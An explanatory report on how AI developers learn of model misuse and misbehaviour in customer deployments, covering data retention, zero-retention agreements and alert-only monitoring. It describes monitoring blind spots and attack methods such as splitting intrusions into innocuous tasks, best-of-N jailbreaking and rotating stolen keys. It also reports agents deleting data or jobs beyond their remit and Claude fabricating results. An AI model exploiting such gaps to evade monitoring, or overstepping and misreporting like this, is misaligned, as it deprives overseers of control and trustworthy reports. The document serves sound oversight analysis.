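# How AI developers learn of model misbehaviour in customer environments they cannot see

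## What a developer can see of a model in use, and where the view stops

Developers of large AI models test them before release, but the models then do much of their work inside other organisations, such as a bank's software team or a hospital's records office. If a model there deletes the wrong file or sends a message nobody asked for, the organisation may notice at once while the developer hears nothing. Yet the developer is the one that can retrain the model, and the same fault may recur wherever else the model is used. The developer's chances of finding out depend first on what it can see for itself, which varies greatly with how it sells the model.

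The *developer* is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (maker of Claude). Laws usually call it the provider. The *customer* is the organisation that puts the model to use, which the European Union's AI Act calls the deployer, and the *end user* is the person who uses what the customer has built. Customers mostly reach a model through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests over the internet to the machines running the model and receive responses. The prompts and responses are the *content*. Everything else about a request, such as its time, its size and the account it came from, is *metadata*. Developers also run *classifiers*, automated systems that score content for signs of harm, and these scores are metadata too.

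Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an *agent* as an AI system that can act through tools, such as by running code or messaging other agents. The model produces only text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and the action. Other software carries out the action and puts the result into the next prompt. Tool calls are therefore part of the content, but the actions often happen on the customer's machines.

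*Misuse* is harmful use of a model that a person intends, as when a criminal asks for help with a break-in. *Misbehaviour* is a harmful or unauthorised action by the model that its user did not ask for. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same distinction, listing "autonomous misbehavior" beside misuse. One example of misbehaviour, from OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), is a system that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. Developers set up their logs largely to catch misuse. OpenAI, for example, keeps what it calls abuse monitoring logs to enforce its usage policies and "mitigate harmful uses of AI". A classifier tuned to what a bad actor would type may not flag a session in which a well-meaning user gives an ordinary instruction and the model does the wrong thing.

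### The developer's own app and the default API

A developer can see the most in its own products. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that conversations stay on file until the user deletes them. OpenAI then removes them from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. It may keep temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also gives a 30-day limit for deleted Claude conversations. OpenAI lets a limited number of authorised staff and outside service providers read consumer chats, but only to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support and troubleshooting, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs every access.

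In such a product the developer also owns the software around the model. Anthropic, for example, can link requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, to one another and follow a job from start to finish. It has used this ability to analyse about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people.

When customers use a model through the API, the developer cannot see the surrounding software, but by default it keeps the text temporarily. OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs for all API use and holds them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or a third party from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Some API features also need to store content to work, so uploaded files and saved conversations remain until the customer deletes them. According to OpenAI's privacy statement for businesses, as of July 2026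 and as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, authorised employees may open stored API data for engineering support, to investigate possible abuse and to comply with the law, and specialised outside contractors may also open it.

Anthropic's default is less clear because two of its documents describe it differently. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that Anthropic automatically deletes API content within 30 days. If a classifier flags a conversation as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. *API and data retention*, part of the company's technical documentation, says that by default Anthropic does not retain conversation content at all, except for its strongest models, which require 30 days of retention. Both statements can be true if 30 days is only an upper limit, but it remains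 unclear whether an investigator at Anthropic could read yesterday's request to one of the other models.

A court can lengthen any of these periods. In June 2025 OpenAI disclosed that a recent court order required it to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations and many API requests and outputs, with an exemption for some companies (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to retain deleted ChatGPT conversations following court order*, 2025). OpenAI says the obligation ended on 26 September 2025.

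### What zero data retention covers

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the developer does not store content after answering a request, with stated exceptions. Customers need the developer's approval. Once OpenAI approves a customer, the customer can apply ZDR to its whole organisation or to single projects. In return, the customer takes responsibility for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. Anthropic's approval covers only one organisation, so a company with several must have ZDR enabled for each.

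The agreement also covers only part of what a developer sells. An API consists of endpoints, addresses that each offer one function. OpenAI's two main endpoints for generating text are eligible, as are its endpoints for audio transcription and embeddings (numerical representations of text that search systems use). Stored conversations, uploaded files, fine-tuning, queued batch jobs and the endpoint for agents are not eligible. With ZDR in force, OpenAI treats every request to the two text endpoints as an instruction not to store the response, even if the customer's software asks for storage. A milder arrangement, Modified Abuse Monitoring, excludes content from the abuse logs but leaves the storage features unchanged.

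Anthropic applies zero data retention (ZDR) to its main text endpoint and to Claude Code when a business uses it with its own API key. ZDR does not cover consumer plans, batch jobs, uploaded files or Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic keeps the record of an agent's session. Anthropic now calls this arrangement "Legacy ZDR" because it has begun to offer another in which the monitored content is kept in the customer's own storage. Customers need special authorisation to use Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos 5 series, under Legacy ZDR.

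The bash tool, which lets Claude issue commands to a computer, runs in the customer's environment and is eligible for ZDR. Anthropic's code execution tool runs in containers (sealed-off computing spaces) that persist on Anthropic's side for up to 30 days, and it is not eligible. A customer who wants ZDR therefore has a reason to let its agents act on its own machines, where Anthropic sees only the results that the customer's software sends back.

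The developer can still check ZDR traffic while a request is being processed, because the model has to read the prompt to answer it and classifiers score the prompt at the same time. OpenAI describes its existing checks as looking at each interaction individually and returning a signal about the type of activity they find. For ZDR customers, it can also stop individual requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says a suspicious request may end in an error message, sometimes partway through an answer, in addition to the account restrictions that apply to everyone. Anthropic keeps the classifier results from ZDR traffic so that it can enforce its usage policy. Once the response has been sent, an employee investigating the request will normally find a score but not the text.

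Both companies keep data from ZDR customers when the law requires it, but their other exceptions differ. OpenAI scans images and files on arrival. If the scan suggests child sexual abuse material, it retains the image for manual review, whatever the customer's agreement, because it must by law report apparent cases. Anthropic reserves the right to hold prompts and responses for up to two years, without further notice to the customer, if its automated systems flag a chat or session. OpenAI has no such standing exception for flagged text. Under a power it calls Safety Retention, it can give a particular customer advance written notice that certain models no longer qualify for ZDR if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risk. It may then store and read whatever its classifiers flag.

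These exceptions are of limited help in detecting misbehaviour because they depend on a classifier or a legal duty, and an agent that ruins its own user's data may trigger neither.

### Models that someone else runs

A customer can also buy a developer's model from a cloud company. What the developer sees then depends on which of the two is the data processor, the company that handles the content on the customer's behalf. On Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business AWS sells access to models, AWS is the processor. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some models allow a setting in which AWS writes nothing to durable storage. Others require retention, but AWS keeps the content in its own systems and does not share it with the developer. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and its successors, but the reviewers work for AWS, which holds the prompts and outputs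 for up to 30 days. For an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing, whichever setting the customer picks. If an AWS reviewer finds a misbehaving agent, Anthropic learns of it only if AWS or the customer reports it to Anthropic.

Bedrock customers can keep their own record if they turn on a feature called invocation logging. It collects every request and response in full, along with the role each call ran under. AWS states that neither AWS nor the developer can see these logs.

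A developer may still handle customers' data when they buy its model through a cloud company. Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions, one with Google as the data processor and one with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that customers of Microsoft's Foundry service can choose to have Claude run on Microsoft's Azure machines, but that Anthropic still operates the service there. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, pointed out that automatic safeguards can send flagged content from such a deployment to Anthropic's own reviewers. It also quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, bars Claude on Foundry because of how the arrangement handles data. By contrast, Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure without any connection to OpenAI's services, and Microsoft's own systems and staff look for harmful content and patterns of abuse.

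With *self-hosting*, the customer runs the model on machines it controls, and no request leaves them. The customer's software writes any records, and the customer decides how long to keep them and who may read them. The developer may know from a licence who the customer is, but often doesn't if the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Some customers rent open-weight models from a cloud company. Microsoft, for instance, hosts other makers' models on Azure and acts as the data processor for them, so the developer's position is much the same as on Bedrock.

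### What full logs leave out

Even a developer that kept every prompt and response, and was allowed to read them all, would lack several facts it needs to recognise misbehaviour. The best evidence of this comes from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, in which the company sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude rate each one for risk and independence.

A developer can see that a model made a tool call but cannot directly see its effect. A log may show that Claude ordered a financial trade, but Anthropic has "no way to determine" whether the trade went through. In one of the groups of calls that scored highest for risk, the agent planted hidden code to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many such cases were tests by security teams. A real theft and a test look alike through the API, so an investigator who followed up every alarming call would spend much of the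 time on tests. The customer's software usually sends the result of an action back in the next prompt, so the log includes it, but this reported result can be incomplete or come from a test system.

The log also doesn't show everything the customer had permitted. Some instructions appear in the prompt, but access rights and approval steps often exist only in the customer's own systems. A colleague may also check the agent's work before it takes effect, without this appearing in the log. Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, that 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and that 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible. All these figures rest on what Claude could infer from the text around each call. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic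 treats the estimates of oversight as upper bounds. Privacy constraints prevented its staff from inspecting the underlying conversations by hand.

Each API request normally carries the conversation so far, so a reader can see what led up to a given action. But Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate requests into one session of work, and a large job may involve several agents, each with its own stream of requests. A deletion that looks reasonable in one stream may contradict an instruction in another. The study also left out any type of activity that too few customers or calls represented. This protects privacy, but research of this kind can then describe only common behaviour and will miss an accident that happens once, at one company.

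The fourth gap is that the developer cannot easily tell one end user from another, because all the requests from a customer's product arrive under the customer's account. OpenAI's partial remedy is the *safety identifier*, a string that the customer attaches to each request and that stays the same for the same end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the user's name or email address, which turns it into a code that does not reveal the original. For people who have not logged in, the customer can send a session number instead. OpenAI recommends the identifiers but does not require them, and they do not carry over from one API or session to another unless the customer sends the same value again. Anthropic and Meta also accept safety identifiers, according to *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a guide from Vercel, which relays requests to many models.

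The identifiers' main use is to let OpenAI block a single end user instead of a whole organisation. If an organisation's requests repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email, and if they continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model unless it can block the individual user. This works well against misuse by users but does little when the model itself misbehaves. If an agent takes a dangerous step that its user never requested, the identifier leads to the user, who may be the victim, and blocking that person leaves the model unchanged for everyone else.

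### An example: a bank's deleted table

A bank uses a coding agent to maintain its internal software. An engineer asks the agent to clear old test data out of a database. The agent's password also works on the production system, which serves real account holders, and the agent runs a command that deletes a table of payment data there. The remaining record of the incident depends on how the bank accesses the model.

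| How the bank uses the model | What the record contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app, on the engineer's personal plan | The whole session: the request, the agent's commands and the database's replies | The developer, typically until the engineer deletes the session and for up to 30 days after |
| API with default logs | Each request and response, including the deletion command and any reply that the bank's software sent back, plus classifier scores | The developer, for up to 30 days at OpenAI |
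| API with ZDR | Metadata and classifier results; the text only if an exception applies | The developer |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | For most models nothing; for the Fable models, prompts and outputs for up to 30 days | AWS, and the bank if it turned on invocation logging |
| Self-hosted model | Whatever the bank's software writes down | The bank |
| Open-weight model | The same, and the developer may not know that the bank uses the model | The bank, or a cloud company that hosts the model for it |

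In every case, the proof that the table was deleted is in the bank's own database records. A developer with complete API logs would have the text of the command, but could not be sure from it that the command ran, that the database was the production one, or that the bank had forbidden such changes. The developer would also need a reason to look. Programmers delete tables every day, and a classifier designed to detect cyberattacks or weapons research is unlikely to flag another deletion. In practice, the log becomes useful when someone at the bank calls and gives the time of the incident.

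That call has to come while the log still exists. The loss of a payments table will probably set off alarms within minutes. If the agent had quietly altered some of the figures instead, an auditor might find the error three months later, when a 30-day log would already be gone.

The developer can learn of such an event in four ways. The first is its own monitoring, if it has any. The second is the customer. The bank may report the fault and attach the conversation, which solves the problem of access for that one case. Anthropic says it keeps material that customers submit as feedback or in bug reports for five years, far longer than ordinary API content. The third is an outsider or a victim, such as a security researcher who reproduces the fault on another system or an account holder whose payments have vanished. OpenAI invites people who build on its API to report safety problems through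 its programme for reporting security flaws. The fourth is the press, which may publish the story before anyone has contacted the developer.

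## The case for letting the developer keep content for a time

A developer that stores prompts and responses for a few weeks can later read what its model did. It can also compare requests that arrived days apart, which it cannot do under ZDR. In June 2026 Anthropic made 30 days of storage a condition of using its strongest models, mainly to allow such comparisons.

A classifier that scores one request at a time catches only misuse that is visible in a single request. Suppose a thief has stolen a bank's API key. On Monday they ask the model which services are running on a list of servers, on Wednesday what an error message from a login page means, and on Friday for a script that copies a database. The bank's own engineers ask for such things every week, so no single request looks wrong, but together they look like a break-in. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives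 the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. It adds that espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

OpenAI agrees that risks often emerge over several interactions, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, made the point to reporters with the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one.

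The same reasoning applies to an agent that fails without anyone's ill intent. If a bank's agent makes one small unexplained correction each night when it balances the accounts, someone reading a single night's session would think it routine, but thirty nights of corrections in the same direction would reveal a fault. Similarly, if the same model deletes one file too many at each of ten companies, a developer holding all ten records could notice a pattern that looks like an isolated accident to each company.

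### The rule of 9 June 2026

The rule applies to Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities substantially exceed those of earlier ones and "create elevated risk if misused". The first two were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners may use, and Claude Fable 5, which is generally available. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The rule also covers later versions, up to 5.2.

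Prompts and outputs from these models are kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Nothing changed for consumers or for businesses without zero data retention (ZDR). Businesses with ZDR could either stay with older models on their existing terms or turn on retention for one workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account) and keep ZDR in the others. On Microsoft's Azure, they needed a separate subscription.

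The rule also creates records that Anthropic does not receive. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company keeps the stored content, and on Bedrock, as described above, AWS employees review it.

Where Anthropic does hold the content, no employee can read it by default. Anthropic says that people can review it only through a controlled process, for example when automated systems flag a conversation for potential harm, and that only a small set of approved reviewers may do so. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. Some customers can also add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access. The content is deleted automatically after 30 days unless it is flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic's usual two-year limit for flagged content applies here too, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid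 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic has also said that it will not train new models on the data or use it for anything other than safety.

### OpenAI's Safety Retention

OpenAI's comparable power, Safety Retention, applies to individual customers instead of models. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a customer over a severe risk and then read what its classifiers flag. Content they don't flag stays under the old terms. The power also covers customers with Modified Abuse Monitoring. A hospital that has signed OpenAI's health-data agreement may still send patient records after OpenAI imposes Safety Retention on it.

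Safety Retention affects far fewer customers and keeps much less text than Anthropic's rule, but OpenAI has to suspect something first. If a thief is using a bank's key unnoticed, OpenAI has no reason to send the bank a notice. If the customer itself is dishonest, it learns from the notice that OpenAI is suspicious. And because OpenAI keeps only flagged content, the record may leave out the harmless-looking steps that make up the pattern. Safety Retention is therefore better for investigating a known concern than for discovering a new one.

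### What stored sessions have caught

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or trying a password. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

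The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. At the peak of this activity, Claude was handling thousands of requests, several each second. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they identified them and warning organisations the group had attacked. They also noticed that far more data was going into Claude than text was coming out, a sign that it was sorting stolen material.

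Some of these clues, such as the rate of requests and the size of inputs and outputs, were metadata that would be visible even under ZDR, so Anthropic might have first noticed the activity without any stored text. But it could not have learned from metadata what the attackers had taken or which intrusions had worked. The case is therefore better evidence that stored content helps an investigation than that it is needed to start one.

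The second case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted roughly fifty organisations. The group, which included two undergraduates, took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

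Anthropic describes what tied the group's work together, though not which clue it found first. The group ran separate streams of work on break-ins, reconnaissance of foreign governments, malware, intelligence collection and the search for flaws in security products. The streams shared tools and servers, and target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions carried over from one session to the next. In one stream, Claude developed ways of breaking into certain network appliances, which could pass for ordinary security research. In another, the group tried to break into the same kinds of appliance at government organisations, so a reader needs both streams to see what the research was for.

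Anthropic uncovered the cyberattacks in the September report without the 30-day rule, since they ran on Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which is a Covered Model. The case for the rule is that it adds traffic from customers with ZDR. A spy is unlikely to win approval for ZDR, but a thief who steals an approved customer's key gets ZDR along with it. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and a French-speaking activist who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has also seen attackers turn a stolen account or key against the customer's own systems and data. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests, which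 is the most direct support for the rule.

There is little evidence from the Covered Models. Across all types of misuse, the September report contains one case that involved them, an attempt at illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The period was short, and Anthropic withdrew both models for part of it. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* dates the withdrawal to 12 June, three days after the rule began. Finding so few cases could mean that the safeguards work or that the monitoring misses misuse.

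Stored content also lets a developer repeat a check that failed the first time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply the classifiers that block help with biological weapons to any traffic from outside contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. The same setting also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. According to rud.is, Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic could not have run this check without the transcripts, though a 30-day store would have held only the last of those eleven months.

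### How far the argument carries over to misbehaviour

Both threat cases are misuse, which is easier to trace across sessions than a model's own faults. Attackers work towards a goal, so they reuse tools, keep lists and go through steps that security staff know well. A faulty model leaves no such trail, and failures with the same cause may turn up at unrelated companies, weeks apart, in different kinds of work. To connect them, the developer would have to compare content from different customers and have some idea of what to look for. Anthropic's study of agents found no reliable way even to join API requests into sessions.

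Anthropic's safeguards also focus on misuse. Its systems flag signs of harm and breaches of its usage policy, and its help page gives misuse as the only reason for the rule. Anthropic does list autonomous misbehaviour beside misuse, as noted above, but it gave no example of a stored record revealing that an ordinary customer's agent had gone wrong. It mentioned agents that engage in destructive behaviour in a list of attempted misuse, as part of sophisticated cyberattacks, although Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* treats them as a separate failing from human abuse.

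Anthropic's own experience suggests that a developer can store content without noticing what is in it. The company monitors its staff's use of Claude for misbehaviour, but the share it checks varies widely between categories of traffic. In one broad category, API requests in which the model uses tools, the monitor covers 0.2% of traffic. According to rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models happened in that category. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) similarly complains that Anthropic did not notice Claude had broken into real systems during test runs until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through 141,006 runs.

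However, the look-back was possible because the runs were on file. In another case, an agent working for an Anthropic employee deleted a large number of computing jobs, and the company found out from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because nobody had logged the session.

Anthropic's investigation of misuse in the espionage case also uncovered some misbehaviour by Claude that nobody had set out to find. Claude had often overstated its results to the attackers and had sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. These cases support keeping content so that a developer can explain misbehaviour once it has a reason to look. They offer much less support for the idea that stored content will provide the first warning.

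### Objections and replies

Banks, hospitals and law firms owe secrecy to their own clients. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets suppliers store personal data under suitable contracts, so Willing (2026) is too sweeping in reporting, in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, that such firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. According to Help Net Security, a firm would have had to add Anthropic to its list of trusted data vendors, notify its own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers or reports on drug safety.

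Anthropic replied that very few people could ever read the content and that the log would record who had. This addresses the worry about snooping, but it does not help a law firm whose rules bar outsiders from reading a document at all, because the log would record a breach without preventing it.

Stored content can also be stolen or demanded in court. In 2025, in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called this "a sweeping and unnecessary demand". The order did not affect enterprise customers or those with ZDR, according to Dataconomy. Automatic deletion limits how much a thief or a court could obtain at any one time, and encryption keys held by the customer further protect against theft. But the rule has an exception for legal duties, so a court could extend the 30 days.

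Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) suggests that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility", because the 30-day retention period matches one in a White House order. That order was about sharing new models with the government, and Forrester offers no evidence that officials sought customers' conversations.

Forrester's stronger complaint is that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. Anthropic could answer that the old terms still applied to the old models, and that customers had to turn retention on before they could use a new one. But Forrester warns that any of a company's software suppliers could switch to Fable 5 overnight, and the company's data would then be stored for 30 days without its agreement.

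The terms of access have also changed. The 9 June version of the help page, copied in lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, allowed employees to open a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. It also promised tools that prevented reviewers from copying or downloading anything. The current page gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when review can occur, and it no longer mentions those tools. Practice may not have changed, but customers who relied on the earlier wording now have a weaker assurance.

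In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it. It still called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Losing customers would also weaken the safety argument for the rule, because a bank that stays on an older model under zero retention, or moves to a competitor that offers it, gives Anthropic no additional content to compare.

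### The reaction and the change of course

Some customers backed the rule at first. Anthropic's page of 9 June carried endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. But TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reported that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of the model while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the data terms. The restriction applied to employees using GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, even though Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to its own customers through the same product, according to The Free Press Journal. Employees could still use other Claude models under ZDR.

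In August OpenAI previewed a way of monitoring its most advanced models without keeping customers' data itself. The next day Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic would still require 30 days of storage but would let businesses hold the content on their own cloud systems. Anthropic announced the arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and said it had worked with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Stripe was again among the supporters, this time welcoming the chance to keep the logs in its own cloud account.

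Anthropic made concessions on who holds the content and who reads it, but still maintained that someone must keep the content and that automated systems must compare it over time. Help Net Security observed that the company argued only for storage over "a meaningful period" and never explained why that should be 30 days. The cases above do not establish how long the period should be either, since the espionage investigation took ten days and the activist's campaign lasted a month.

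Until the new system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with ZDR. The 30-day rule still applies to ZDR customers who have not been told they are eligible. For eligible customers, Anthropic has accepted for some months the blind spot that it called essential to close in its August report. It may consider these customers unlikely to misuse the models, but their keys could still be stolen or their agents could malfunction.

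## The case for leaving content with the customer and sending out only alerts

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted that a developer can look for patterns over time without holding its customers' content. The customer keeps the prompts and responses, and automated systems search them. When these systems find something suspicious, they issue a *safety signal*, a short alert that may give a category and severity but leaves out the text that caused it.

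The argument shares with the 30-day rule the premise that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it keeps something from one request to the next. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, attributes this view to Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research. In Gogia's view, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in August about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the evidence and the developer to hold only the alert. On 1 September Anthropic announced a system that also leaves the evidence with the customer.

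The large US banks did not object to monitoring itself, but they had pressed for this division of labour. Anthropic says that its business customers have long monitored their own staff for insider threats and wanted help monitoring agents the same way. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large banks, spent months on the terms, according to Help Net Security. The group's president, Scott DePasquale, said they had defined who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Wells Fargo said in its endorsement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

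These customers also agreed that a person should check what the software flags, because a person can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. They wanted that person to be one of their own employees, whom they had already trained and cleared to see sensitive material.

The argument is about safety as well as privacy, because a bank that would have stayed on an older model to avoid the 30-day rule can now use the new one and let the software search its logs. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik told CBINEWS that such systems may lower the barriers to AI in finance and healthcare, though whether they satisfy laws such as the GDPR depends on the details.

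### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. The earlier example of the thief with a bank's stolen API key illustrates how it should work. The thief's requests on Monday, Wednesday and Friday look harmless individually.

Each request reaches OpenAI's machines as usual. The existing classifiers there score it individually and probably find nothing wrong. In the version that preserves zero data retention (ZDR), the prompts and responses then stay in storage that the bank controls. In August OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. It said its staff would have no copy of those keys.

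Automated systems next examine related interactions together, so they may connect the three requests. OpenAI wants them to catch people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, accounts that work together and threats that look like routine research. It also wants to keep agents "within the bounds of their intended authority", so the plan covers misbehaviour by agents as well as by users. OpenAI did not explain in its preview how the software decides which interactions are related, or how far back it looks.

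If the software detects a risk, OpenAI receives only a category and a severity. The bank receives the full alert and can look up the conversations in its own systems. OpenAI's staff cannot open the content even after the software has flagged it. This is the main difference from the 30-day rule, under which a flag is the usual reason for a reviewer to look at the content.

OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can appeal, explain that the activity was legitimate or help OpenAI investigate confirmed abuse, and it may choose to share content when doing so. It may sometimes feel pressure to share. For example, if its own security team set off the alert while testing its defences, the bank may have to show OpenAI the conversation or accept a restriction on its account.

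OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. A version of its developer documentation from after 24 September lists Private Safety Processing among the data controls and refers customers to the white paper and a setup guide, but gives no launch date. The system is for businesses and API users. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that it does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans.

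### "ZDR with" and "Private Retention with"

The documentation describes two arrangements that share the name Private Safety Processing but store the content in different places. Under *ZDR with Private Safety Processing*, the customer keeps the content and must set up the storage and meet further technical and operational requirements. The existing limits on which endpoints qualify for ZDR still apply.

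Under *Private Retention with Private Safety Processing*, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted abuse monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. No person reviews the logs unless the law requires it. OpenAI reserves the right to impose this on particular customers, without suspecting them of anything, by declaring certain models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring after notifying them in writing. Safety Retention requires a severe risk but lets staff read flagged content.

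Private Retention is available only for the two main text endpoints and a newer endpoint called Decisions. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for the automated review. Sampling reduces the amount of stored text but makes patterns harder to find. If the sample included the thief's question on Wednesday but not the one on Monday, the software would have fewer requests to connect.

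It is also unclear who controls the encryption keys. In August OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to any content in its storage. In its documentation, OpenAI describes the Private Retention logs as encrypted but does not say who holds the keys, and it allows for human review when the law requires it. OpenAI could not carry out such a review alone if only the customer had the key. Customers that OpenAI moves to Private Retention would therefore want to know whether the August promise applies to them. OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of the white paper for more information.

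### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system entered public beta on 24 November 2026, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). It has three options that a customer can turn on separately: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer manages, and fully automated review. None of them changes how the model behaves or what the API costs. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing the data, reading and writing it, and moving it out.

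In the full arrangement, which Anthropic calls EFS ZDR, the record of prompts and responses, called Sealed Safety Data, goes to the customer's storage. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Anthropic told customers that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. Automated systems then analyse a *rolling window* of traffic, which adds new requests as the oldest drop out. Anthropic did not give the window's length in its announcement. The systems look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen or leaked customer credentials.

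When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a record called a *Safety Case*, which contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team can fetch it from the company's cloud storage or through an API, and can also feed it into the software that collects security alerts from the rest of the company. At the bank with the stolen key, an employee would open the Safety Case, find the conversations in the bank's own records and decide whether to cancel the key. Pogorelec reports that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can review the content, and that Anthropic does not use it to train models or classifiers.

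Anthropic's technical documentation makes the promise less clear. It describes EFS ZDR as one form of ZDR and does not exempt it from the two-year exception for flagged content. If the exception applies to EFS ZDR, Anthropic could keep a copy of the conversations that matter most to a customer. The exception may cover only the older arrangement, but Anthropic has not said so in the documentation.

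Customers also give up some features. Under EFS ZDR, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and does not run Managed Agents sessions. A customer that manages its own encryption key loses structured outputs on the Fable and Mythos models. Structured outputs make the model answer in a fixed format that other software can process. The API also rejects some requests that use message threads, which save the customer from resending a whole conversation.

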